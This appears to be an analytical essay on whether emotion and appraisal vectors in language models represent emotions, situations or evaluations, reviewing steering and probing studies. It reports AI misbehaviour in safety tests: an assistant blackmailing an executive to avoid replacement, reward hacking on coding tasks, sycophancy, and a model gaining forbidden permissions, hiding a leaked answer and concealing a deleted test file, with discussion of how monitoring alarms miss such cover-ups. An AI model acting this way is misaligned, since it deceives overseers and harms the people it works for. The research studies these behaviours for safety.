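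The reading may reflect anger at the request, since it falls when the Assistant moves on. But it may also reflect the wording, which changes at the same point from "exploit" and "vulnerable" to a polite offer of help. Any anger could also be about the user, the game's owners or the features themselves. A control would have the user ask for help with two things, such as this game and a charity's newsletter, and vary which of them exploits people. The object of any anger would then change, while the vocabulary could stay nearly the same.

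In another transcript, a user writes confused technical jargon, and the "afraid" vector becomes active as the model considers whether the user may be unwell. The researchers interpret this as concern for the user's wellbeing. But the same activation could accompany fear of the user, so it doesn't show on its own whether the model represents the user as in danger or as the source of danger.

In the last case, a user asks the Assistant to find the payment terms in section 3 of "the contract I attached", but there is no attachment. The reading for the "surprised" vector is minimal during the user's message and rises sharply when the model writes in its reasoning that it can't see a file. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector may respond broadly to violated assumptions. If so, it represents the unexpected, which is the formal object of surprise, as much as it represents a surprised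 character.

The object of the surprise here would be the fact that the contract is missing, since the conversation contains no contract to be surprised at. To test whether the model's representation of surprise includes that fact, a researcher could write conversations in which the user mentions a contract and an invoice but attaches only one. The contract would be missing from half the conversations and the invoice from the other half. The "surprised" vector might be equally active in both halves. The researcher would then need to check whether the vector's activity at the words "contract" and "invoice", or some other part of the activations that varies with the surprise, distinguishes the missing document from the attached one.

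## Do emotion vectors drive behaviour, or stand in for the situation?

The anger vector was strongly active while Claude reasoned about the gambling request, but that doesn't show that it contributed to the refusal. To find out whether emotion vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used them to steer Claude in tests of blackmail, cheating and flattery. The effects were large, but it is less clear what the vectors changed inside the model to produce them.

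### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is about to restrict or replace it, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone.

In one transcript, activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first emails and jumped when Kyle replied to a colleague who had seen him with the other woman: "I'm begging you to keep this private." It rose again when Alex learned that the restrictions would start in less than two hours, and stayed high while Alex reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to threaten Kyle. The same vector was active for Kyle's desperation about his marriage and Alex's desperation about the restrictions.

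The researchers give steering strengths as a fraction of the typical length of an activation, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector one-twentieth as long. These are the results for one version of the blackmail scenario and for one coding task on which the model could cheat:

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
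| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

(Goldenberg and Gross attribute the 72 per cent to adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" together, but these were separate runs.)

Steering also changed how Alex reasoned. One transcript with "desperate" added ends, "I have to threaten Kyle. It's my only chance to survive." Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" made Alex confident, untroubled by ethics and more likely to blackmail. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so valence alone can't explain the results.

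The "desperate" vector was made by averaging, so it should contain nothing about Kyle. The emails supplied the emotion's object, much as the position of the steering did in Berg and Kaiser's experiment, so the success of steering doesn't favour either the state view or the appraisal view.

### Cheating and flattery

Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the task it was meant to measure. In the coding task in the table, Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers, but the time limit for the longest list was about a fifth of what Python's built-in function needed. The test lists happened to be evenly spaced, like 0, 1, 2, 3, so a formula could give the total without adding up the numbers. One cheating solution checked ten entries and then applied the formula, which would give a wrong answer for any list that broke the pattern later.

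In one transcript, the reading for the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed and dropped once its cheat passed the tests. Across seven such tasks, increasing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. The same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent.

When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model's reasoning included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added the "desperate" vector, the example transcript read like composed problem-solving, with no clear sign of emotion. But the "desperate" vector made Alex's reasoning frantic in the blackmail test, so its influence isn't always hidden.

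Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, even though adding "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. Subtracting these vectors made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations. With "loving" added at strength 0.1, it encouraged the user to stop fearing the gift. With "calm" subtracted, it swore, announced a mental breakdown and demanded that the user see a psychiatrist immediately.

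### Peiris's alternative

These experiments show that adding an emotion vector changes behaviour. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions whether the vector represents an emotion, and suggests that the model represents situations instead, such as that of an agent under pressure and running out of options. In the text models learn from, such agents often resort to extreme measures, so the model continues the pattern. People also tend to call such agents desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters would pick up part of the model's representation of their situation, even if emotions played no part in how the model organised that representation.

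On Peiris's hypothesis, steering with an emotion vector would still work where emotion and situation directions overlap, but emotion probes would miss whatever lies outside the overlap. Suppose the direction for running out of options is (0.6, 0.8) and the "desperate" vector is (1, 0). Adding twice the "desperate" vector to an activation raises the reading for running out of options by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If only the reading for running out of options affected cheating, steering with "desperate" would still increase cheating. But if the model represented being watched along (0, 1), the "desperate" reading would stay the same no matter how strongly the model represented being watched.

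### Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

Most of Peiris's evidence comes from the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published this report on capabilities and safety tests in April 2026. Many of the experiments used earlier versions of that model.

In one experiment, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers cut each session off just before the damage and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think and more likely to act destructively. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

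Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism isn't, and argues that their shared effect makes sense if both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context. But anxiety and perfectionism both lead people to double-check their work, and they are still different things. Anthropic offers a simpler explanation, that positive emotion vectors push the model to act now and negative ones push it to stop and think. The result counts against the hope that a calmer model is always safer.

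Peiris sees a conflict between this result and the finding that negative emotion vectors became more active when Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, sometimes before it reward hacked. Desperation and paranoia could have different effects, so a conflict over negative emotions in general is not very troubling. Frustration is harder to explain, because steering towards it reduced destructive actions, yet the "frustrated" vector also became more active during repeated failure. The card reports no steering in the failure episodes, so frustration may have accompanied the cheating without causing it.

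In one of those episodes, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose, then dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, and spiked when it briefly doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong answer is anomalous if the vectors track functional emotions. I would expect any student who believes a bad proof is good to feel satisfied with it, because emotions depend on how someone evaluates a situation, and that evaluation can be mistaken.

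Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating in Sonnet 4.5, steering the model towards desperation should have made it look desperate. But people can be desperate without showing it, and she leaves out the blackmail runs, where the model's reasoning did become frantic. She later writes that desperation steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. This is the reverse of what happened in the coding example, where steering changed the behaviour but not the tone.

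Peiris's strongest point concerns two cover-ups for which, as she says, the card gives no emotion vector readings. In one, Mythos Preview gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code designed to disable itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally came across the answer to its task and submitted it with a wider margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic studied both episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break each activation down into a few active features from a large collection. Features for strategic manipulation were active in both. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, whose descriptions can include invented details.

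She adds that the verbaliser described the concealment in strategic terms, not emotional ones. But in some other episodes in the card, the tools that Peiris wants to compare with emotion vectors also found emotion concepts. When the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and didn't mention this in its report, the verbaliser described worry about a penalty. When the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them, a sparse autoencoder feature for guilt and shame became active.

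### Would using both tools settle it?

Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features to the same episodes. If the emotion readings stayed flat during a cover-up while the concealment features were active, the emotion vectors would be missing something important. For the task failures, she would check whether features related to cheating became active before "desperate" or at the same time. If so, she thinks desperation would be a by-product.

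She also suggests measuring how similar the concealment features are to the emotion vectors. Anthropic has done this for a feature representing unsafe code. The ten most similar emotion vectors were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity was only 0.13. Squared, that is 0.017, so each of those three vectors on its own accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature.

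A flat reading during a cover-up would reveal a serious blind spot in emotion-based monitoring. It would not show that "desperate", when active, is only a proxy for the situation, since someone can cheat out of desperation and later hide the evidence calmly. The order of events wouldn't settle the matter either. If a feature for having no options left came before "desperate", that would fit appraisal theory, which holds that evaluating a situation helps to produce an emotion. Researchers would need to hold the model's representation of the situation fixed while changing the emotion, and then do the reverse.

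### When a task is going badly

Peiris's note seems to have received no published reply. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), the closest later experiment, looked for a direction that represents a task going badly. Three open models wrote stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, that went either well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotion words. The direction was the average activation for the bad stories minus the average for the good ones. Its reading rose with the number of failed attempts reported in a message, but not with the reported running time.

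The researchers then gave one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, a coding task with contradictory tests and subtracted various directions at strength 0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Hard, but making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task going badly | 39% |
| Its emotional part alone | 33% |
| The rest of it alone | 70% |

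A direction for how the task was going reduced cheating more than desperation did, which on its own seems to support Peiris. The last two rows come from splitting that direction into the part that a combination of 53 emotion directions could reproduce and the remainder. The emotional part made up only about a third of the direction (measured by squared length), but it had a much larger effect than the remainder at equal strength. So in this case, what mattered for cheating didn't lie mostly outside the emotion directions. Peiris could still reply that all 53 partly describe situations.

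Doubling the steering strength stopped the cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed. Subtracting too much desperation also interfered with its recognition of failure. This could mean that the emotion and the evaluation are hard to separate inside the model. It could also be general damage, since steering this strongly lowered the model's maths scores too.

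Subtracting the direction also reduced cheating in Gemma-4-31B, from 42 to 20 per cent, but had no effect on a second task with ambiguous rules. It also reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B, although the reading was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. In Qwen, the doses that worked were about ten times the rise that occurs naturally before a cheat, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think the direction explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

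### Are situations so different from appraisals?

Peiris contrasts situations with emotions, but several of the dimensions she proposes resemble appraisal dimensions. The severity of an agent's constraints and the number of actions open to it both affect whether it can cope. The reversibility of consequences is close to Lazarus's theme for sadness, an irrevocable loss. Peiris doesn't draw this comparison, and the likelihood of being monitored has no obvious counterpart among the appraisal dimensions. If the comparison is right, her hypothesis competes with the state view more than with the appraisal view, because the "desperate" vector would encode something like "few ways left to get what is needed", which is itself an evaluation.

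An appraisal also depends on what someone wants. A chess player who is trying to lose may be delighted to run out of good moves. Researchers could write pairs of stories in which a character's options narrow in the same way, but the character wants to succeed in one and fail in the other. A representation of the bare situation should be the same in both stories, while a representation of the character's appraisal should differ.

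Even then, the appraisal might have no particular object. "An agent with narrowing options" could equally describe a programmer with failing tests, a tenant facing eviction, or Alex. Peiris's hypothesis is therefore closest to the intermediate possibility, that a feature encodes a formal object but not the thing that has it.

### Changing words and removing directions

Steering may also work simply by making certain words more likely. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies directions for valence and arousal in three open models. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused 86.5 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Steering towards lower arousal raised the refusal rate to 93.5 per cent, and steering by the same amount towards higher arousal reduced it to 59.5 per cent.

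Their explanation is that words typical of refusals, such as "can't", differ in valence and arousal from words typical of compliance, such as "Here". Steering changes the balance between these words, and the rest of the answer follows from that. To test this, they froze the model's scores for 21 such words at their values for the first word of the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5 to 26 per cent, while freezing the scores for 21 random words changed nothing.

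Refusals clearly depend on those words, but the evidence that steering works through them is weaker. With the scores frozen, slightly lowering arousal still raised refusals from 26 to 44 per cent, a larger change than the rise from 86.5 to 90 per cent without freezing. Steering could have altered the scores before the researchers froze them, so this result neither refutes nor confirms their explanation.

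A few words are less likely to determine whether Alex commits blackmail than whether a model refuses a request, because blackmail requires Alex to connect the affair with the deadline and compose a careful email. A slightly higher chance of writing "urgent" early in its reasoning might still affect everything that follows. Sun and colleagues tested only refusal and sycophancy, and they don't claim that word probabilities are the only mechanism. Their sycophancy results also seem to conflict with those from Claude. Lowering arousal made their models less likely to agree with a user's opinions, whereas adding "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, though on a different kind of test.

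Steering adds something that the model might not otherwise have used. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, instead ablated eight emotion directions, removing everything along them, while two small Qwen models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Any damage to the activations might reduce accuracy, so they also removed random directions, matched to change the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

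The models therefore seem to use some information along the emotion directions even when nobody adds it. But joy and anger also differ in valence, so removing their directions removes some of the distinction between positive and negative that the task requires. Khan and colleagues accept that they haven't shown a uniquely emotional mechanism. Researchers could usefully apply the same kind of control to reward hacking, by removing the emotion directions while a model fails at a task and checking whether cheating falls more than it does after an equally large random change.

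### What would an alarm for desperation detect?

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors, so that a strong "desperate" reading could trigger closer checks on a model's output, a human review or an attempt to calm the model. In the blackmail transcript, such an alarm could have gone off at Kyle's email, before Alex had done anything wrong. The "desperate" vector also became active when a user had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice, and when Claude noticed during a coding session that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

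The tenant needs help, the coding session may need a larger budget, and Alex needs supervision. A high desperation reading doesn't distinguish these cases because it doesn't identify who is desperate or what about. The separate directions for speakers and listeners might help identify who is desperate, but not what they are desperate about.

An alarm for negative emotion would also miss some dangers. Anthropic found that before Mythos Preview's destructive actions, positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. The alarm would therefore have been less likely to go off in the sessions that turned destructive.

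Choosing a threshold is difficult too. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that in 73 per cent of the Qwen runs without cheating, the reading at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative. It was larger in a cheating run than in an honest one 77 per cent of the time. After Qwen cheated, the reading fell almost to the level of runs on solvable tasks, so a check at the end would have shown nothing unusual.

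A general alarm is still useful because its designers don't need to know in advance what will go wrong. Anthropic says that signs of negative emotion during training sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed tasks. A probe that required someone to name the problem first would have helped little.

The alarm could be the first of two steps. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training with sparse autoencoder features, it flagged transcripts with unusually high readings and used Claude to sort them into groups. It discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. A similar check could dismiss the alarm at Kyle's email. The check would be less reliable for a transcript like the composed coding example, where the reviewer could see the failed tests but would have to guess whether the desperation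 was about them.

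## Can a model's appraisals be read and changed?

If the "desperate" vector partly encodes an appraisal, such as having few options left, researchers could look for appraisals directly instead of starting from emotion words. They would need texts with appraisal ratings. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used crowd-enVENT, a collection in which each contributor described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, then rated how they had appraised it from 1 to 5. The writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" felt proud and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the extent to which someone else caused it. The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" felt fear and rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

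According to the paper's main text, the collection has 6,800 descriptions, 13 emotion labels and 23 appraisal ratings, but the appendix lists only 21 appraisals, and its counts for the separate emotions add up to about 6,000. Ten models with one to 14 billion parameters read the descriptions and chose the writer's emotion from the 13 labels. Each matched the writer's own label at least about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for human readers and 7 per cent for guessing. For each model, Tak and colleagues then analysed only the descriptions where its label matched the writer's, which left at least 2,700.

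This filter makes sense for studying how a model reaches a correct answer, but it favours typical cases. It would probably exclude Klinger's example of the writer who was proud of organising her aunt's funeral, because a model would likely answer "sadness". The appraisal matters most in such cases, because the event alone suggests the wrong emotion.

### Reading an appraisal

Tak and colleagues first looked for the layers that determine the model's answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, linear probes for emotion at the last token of the prompt improved until about layer 10 and hardly at all after that. Patching attention outputs from one description into another transferred the emotion best in layers 9 to 11. Layer 9 was also the first in which the last token attended to emotionally important words in the description. The probing and patching results in the other nine models were similarly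 concentrated in the middle layers.

They then trained a separate probe for each appraisal in Llama 3.2 1B. An appraisal probe is a linear regression, which predicts the writer's rating r from the activation x:

r = v · x + b

Here v is the direction for the appraisal, v · x measures the activation along it, and b is a constant. The probes did poorly in the early layers and improved until about layer 10, much as the emotion probes had. The ratings remained readable from there through the last layer.

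### Changing one appraisal at a time

Appraisals tend to occur together, so their directions overlap, and adding one direction also raises the reading for another. Suppose the direction for other-agency is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for unpleasantness is (1, 0). Adding the first raises the other-agency reading by 1 and the unpleasantness reading by 0.6. If the model then answers "anger", either increase could be the cause.

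Tak and colleagues isolated other-agency by removing the part of its direction that a combination of the other appraisal directions could reproduce. In the example, that part is 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8). They rescaled the remainder to length one, giving (0, 1), and added a multiple of it to the activation. Adding any multiple of this direction leaves the unpleasantness reading unchanged. In general, if P projects onto the space that the other appraisal directions span, the isolated direction is z = v − Pv, and the intervention replaces x with x + βz/‖z‖. A positive β raises the appraisal and a negative β lowers it.

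At layer 9, raising other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made the model answer "guilt" more often. This fits the theory's distinction between Mara's anger at the jeweller who broke her watch and her guilt at having washed it. But low other-agency could also mean that nobody was to blame, as in the flood, in which case the theory predicts sadness. The shift to guilt suggests that the direction runs from "someone else did it" to "I did it" rather than to "nobody did it".

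Raising pleasantness increased joy and pride, while lowering it increased sadness, guilt and anger. Tak and colleagues also changed pleasantness and other-agency together, but they describe one of the results inconsistently. Their main text reports that making events more pleasant and more other-caused produced pride and eliminated joy. The caption to the corresponding figure reports an increase in joy. The appendix probably explains the clash, since it reports pride without joy when the researchers *lowered* other-agency. That is also what the theory predicts, because people are usually proud of what they did themselves. On this reading, the caption is right and the main text has the direction of the change wrong:

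| | Other-agency raised | Other-agency lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness raised | More joy | More pride, no joy |
| Pleasantness lowered | More anger | More guilt and fear, no anger |

The effects depended heavily on the layer. In the early layers, the same interventions often had implausible effects, such as reducing joy and pride when they increased pleasantness. In the last layers they had little effect, although the probes could still read the appraisals there. So even if a probe reads an appraisal successfully, changing that appraisal may not change the model's answer.

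Tak and colleagues explain this by comparing the appraisal directions with the emotion directions. The similarities were psychologically plausible throughout the model. They were strongest in the early layers, began to fade around layer 10 and were close to zero at the end. The researchers propose that appraisals provide a foundation for representing emotions, and that the two representations become separate once the model has determined its answer.

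The similarities in early layers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the appraisal probes were least accurate there. Two inaccurate probes can still resemble each other if both respond to the same words. For example, probes for unpleasantness and sadness might both respond to "died" before the model has evaluated anything.

### Appraisal or emotion?

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse. Adding the other-agency direction changes the model's answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally works out who was responsible and infers the emotion from that.

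The probes read the last token, where the model is about to name an emotion, and people who report anger usually report high other-agency too. A probe could therefore predict the other-agency rating fairly well just by detecting that the answer will be "anger". The projection would not correct this, because it removes the other appraisals from the direction but not the emotions.

The pattern across layers fits this suspicion. Adding an emotion direction worked much better from layer 9 onwards, including in late layers where the appraisal directions had stopped working. The appraisal directions changed the answer where they still resembled emotion directions, and lost their effect as the resemblance faded. That could be because appraisals have already shaped the emotion by then, as Tak and colleagues believe, or because the appraisal directions only worked through their overlap with emotion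 directions.

Two further experiments would help answer this question. Researchers could test the other-agency probe on descriptions of anger alone, so that the emotion label can't be used to predict the rating, and see whether the probe distinguishes anger at others from anger at oneself. They could also remove the appraisal directions, instead of adding to them, and check whether the model gets worse at inferring emotions.

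### A score for the event, or for someone in it?

Even if the probes read appraisals, they give one score per dimension for a whole description, because the contributors, like Ellsworth and Smith's students, rated their events as wholes. The other-agency probe would return a single number for Mara's breakfast, covering both the bill, which was somebody else's fault, and the scan result, which was nobody's. It might well return the same number if the objects of her anger and relief were swapped.

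The result therefore best fits the intermediate possibility, a formal object without a particular one. The model is also inferring the writer's appraisals, so the experiment gives no reason to think that it made any of its own.

Later work on the same kind of data has mostly gone back to emotion labels. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) combined crowd-enVENT with three other collections of personal descriptions and used sparse autoencoders to find features that affect a model's choice among six emotions. Disgust features were often active alongside anger features. In some models, the disgust features also fell into groups, one for contamination and bodily revulsion and another for violations of social norms. Shu and colleagues found these groups by reading the examples that activated the features most strongly, so the evidence is informal, but it suggests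 that some features represent the kind of object an emotion is about. Averaging all the disgust stories into one vector would lose the distinction between disgust at rotten food and disgust at cruel behaviour.

The closest successor to the appraisal probes is a study of blame, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026). It uses stories with several people and asks the model about each person separately. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and chooses their building anyway, and a soldier who also knows helps carry out the strike. The workers are injured. The model rates each person's responsibility as "high", "medium", "low" or "no", and also rates how much blame each deserves.

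The probes read five properties: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, knew or should have known the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. In the artillery story, the foreknowledge probe should be positive for the platoon leader and negative for the general. The events are the same for both, so a probe that scored only the whole situation could not distinguish them. Yu and colleagues tested the probes on types of story absent from the probes' training data, to make it harder for them to rely on familiar plots.

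They isolated each direction with nearly the same projection that Tak and colleagues used, and compared its effects with those of a random direction and of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The earlier appraisal interventions lacked both comparisons. They could read some of the five properties from the models' activations, and changing those properties moved judgements of responsibility and blame in the directions psychological theory predicts.

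This is an advance towards reading an evaluation of something in particular, but it has two limits. First, the question names the person, and the probe reads the activation just before the model answers. The model may therefore work out what the general knew only when asked, rather than while reading the story. Second, blaming the platoon leader differs from being angry at him, though the two are close enough that the method could carry over to a story like Mara's.

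### Do models appraise events as people do?

In *Do Machines Think Emotionally?* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues asked models for appraisal ratings instead of reading them from activations. The current version, retitled *Too Categorical to be Human*, compares eight models with 41 people in the United States. It uses 270 short scenarios, written to evoke 15 emotions, and 17 questions based on Smith and Ellsworth's dimensions. The models answered every question, while each person rated 30 scenarios.

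The 17 ratings for a scenario make it a point in a 17-dimensional space, so each emotion becomes a cloud of points. Bhattacharyya and colleagues divided the distance between different emotions' clouds by the distance between two random halves of the same emotion's cloud. The ratio was 1.29 for people and between 1.90 and 2.53 for the models. The models therefore separated emotions such as fear and anger more sharply than people did, relative to the variation within each emotion.

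Part of the gap comes from noise in the human profiles, each of which averages fewer than four people's ratings. When the researchers added the same amount of noise to the models' ratings, the ratios fell to between 1.51 and 1.80, still above the human figure. The gap also remained when they removed the emotion's name from the prompt, so naming the emotion doesn't explain it.

A classifier also identified the emotion more accurately from the models' ratings than from people's. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.26 for people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 for the models'. A different classifier, which only had to tell anger from guilt, was right 77 per cent of the time with people's ratings and at least 99 per cent of the time with any model's. Across emotions in general, responsibility made a larger difference to the models' ratings. Emotions that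 differ in who is responsible were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart in the models' ratings as emotions that agree on it. The ratio in people's ratings was 1.06, which could be chance.

These patterns are in the models' answers, not their activations, and the eight models don't include the one whose appraisals Tak and colleagues changed. The patterns still strengthen the doubt about those probes. If a model's appraisal ratings for anger are nearly always the same, a probe can predict them almost as well by detecting anger as by detecting the appraisals, so it has little chance to learn the difference. Researchers who want to separate the two will need unusual cases, such as anger at oneself or guilt over something nobody could have prevented.

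### Appraising for oneself and for others

In the first version of their study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues criticised earlier work for asking models only about other people's appraisals. A model that judges how someone else would see an event may draw on stereotypes about that person, so they wanted the model's own appraisals. Their prompts begin "Imagine you are a person who", and they ran a version beginning "Consider a person who" for comparison.

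Ratings of effort or exertion changed reliably in 21 cases between the first-person and third-person versions. All 21 were lower in the third person, and all involved negative emotions. Two models also rated scenarios about contempt as less unpleasant for someone else. But four of the eight models showed no reliable change for any combination of emotion and appraisal, and Muse Glimmer 30B accounted for 38 of the 59 changes overall. Phi-4 rated the other person's understanding of some situations as lower than its own, while Muse Glimmer rated it as higher. The ratings distinguished the emotions even more clearly in the third-person version than in the first-person one.

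The first-person prompts probably don't reveal how a model appraises things for itself. The wording "Imagine you are a person who" has it play a human character, so both versions are about an imagined person and differ mainly in grammar. A better test would use events that affect the Assistant's own task, such as the missing contract or the impossible time limit, and check whether appraisal probes trained on human stories give sensible readings there.

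## Do models represent how good or bad a particular thing is?

The appraisals in crowd-enVENT belonged to the people who wrote the descriptions. But when a model chooses between two tasks, it will carry out the one it picks. If it represents one task as better than the other, that is a simple evaluation of a particular thing, and it needn't be a guess about how somebody else felt.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such evaluations in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They call a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, for example, while representing it as cold is only descriptive. An evaluative representation is much less than a full appraisal, because it could represent Mara's bill as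 bad but not as somebody else's fault.

A probe that predicts a model's choices may be detecting what kind of task it is, rather than how good the model considers it. For example, if a model usually prefers maths to other work, a probe that only detects maths will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore set two further conditions. The probe's reading for a task has to change when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along the probe's direction has to change what the model chooses.

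### From choices to a preference vector

The researchers collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They gave the model two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each task, so that the differences in utility matched how often the model chose one task over another. The calculation assumes that a task's appeal varies a little from one occasion to the next, and that the model chooses whichever task appeals more at the time. On a suitable scale, a task with a utility one unit higher is chosen about 84 per cent of the time, and a task with a utility two units higher about 98 per cent.

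Next, they showed the model each task on its own and recorded the activation at the token that ends the user's message. They fitted a linear probe, of the same form as the appraisal probes, to predict the task's utility from this activation, and called the probe's direction the preference vector. The probe scores one task at a time, and we know the score is about that task only because the prompt contains nothing else to evaluate.

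On new tasks, the predicted utilities correlated with the measured ones at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers trained the probe on 13 of the 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A comparison probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text says, did worse, especially on unfamiliar topics. The preference vector therefore seems to capture more than the subject of a task.

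### Cheese and an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to change the models' preferences. For tasks about the subject in the instruction, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95 in both models.

A probe could do well on this test by detecting a warm word near "cheese", so another test set preferences against each other. A model might be told that it loves cheese and finds maths tedious, and then be given a maths problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. In another version, two ten-sentence biographies differed in a single sentence, which gave the character either a fascination with TED talks on AI or a dislike of them. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching the changed sentence had the largest difference in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.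 A general improvement in mood would instead have raised the scores of all the tasks together.

The most striking test used an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and supplied replies that did what each request asked. These are the average scores for the harmful conversations minus those for the harmless ones, on Gemma:

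| Probe trained on | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored harmful conversations higher, even though the researchers had trained it only on the Assistant's choices. The text encoder's scores didn't reverse, although it processed the same conversations, including the persona's instructions. This suggests that the preference vector tracks what is good from the point of view of whichever character the model is playing.

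The reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both points on Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse. The text encoder's scores also reversed for true and false statements when the model was instructed to lie. So the encoder's scores also contain some evaluation, and the two probes differ only in degree.

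### The same vector in two places

For the steering test, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt, then added the preference vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At a strength of 0.06, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the signs, it chose that same task about 1 per cent of the time. The effect was just as strong when one task was harmful and the other wasn't, and a random vector of the same length had no effect.

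This is close to swapping the objects of Mara's anger and relief. The tasks and the vector stay the same, and the vector contains nothing about either task. The researchers change only where they put the vector, and the model's preference changes with its position. A general direction for good and bad can therefore act as an evaluation of a particular object when it is present at that object's tokens. In Mendelovici's terms, the direction is like an unbound property, and its position in the text binds it to something.

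The same method worked on part of a longer document. In one scenario, a finance chief wants help with an email that would tip off a friend about a secret acquisition. Adding the vector at the passage about the tip-off suppressed the ethical warning Gemma would otherwise have given. In harmless versions of such scenarios, subtracting the vector at the matching passage made Gemma invent an ethical problem 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when it was subtracted at a neutral passage of similar length.

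In all these experiments, the researcher chooses what is being evaluated by choosing which tokens to alter. The experiments show that a model can use an evaluation located at a task's tokens, as Berg and Kaiser's experiment showed for the zones, but they don't show that the model normally produces an evaluation there.

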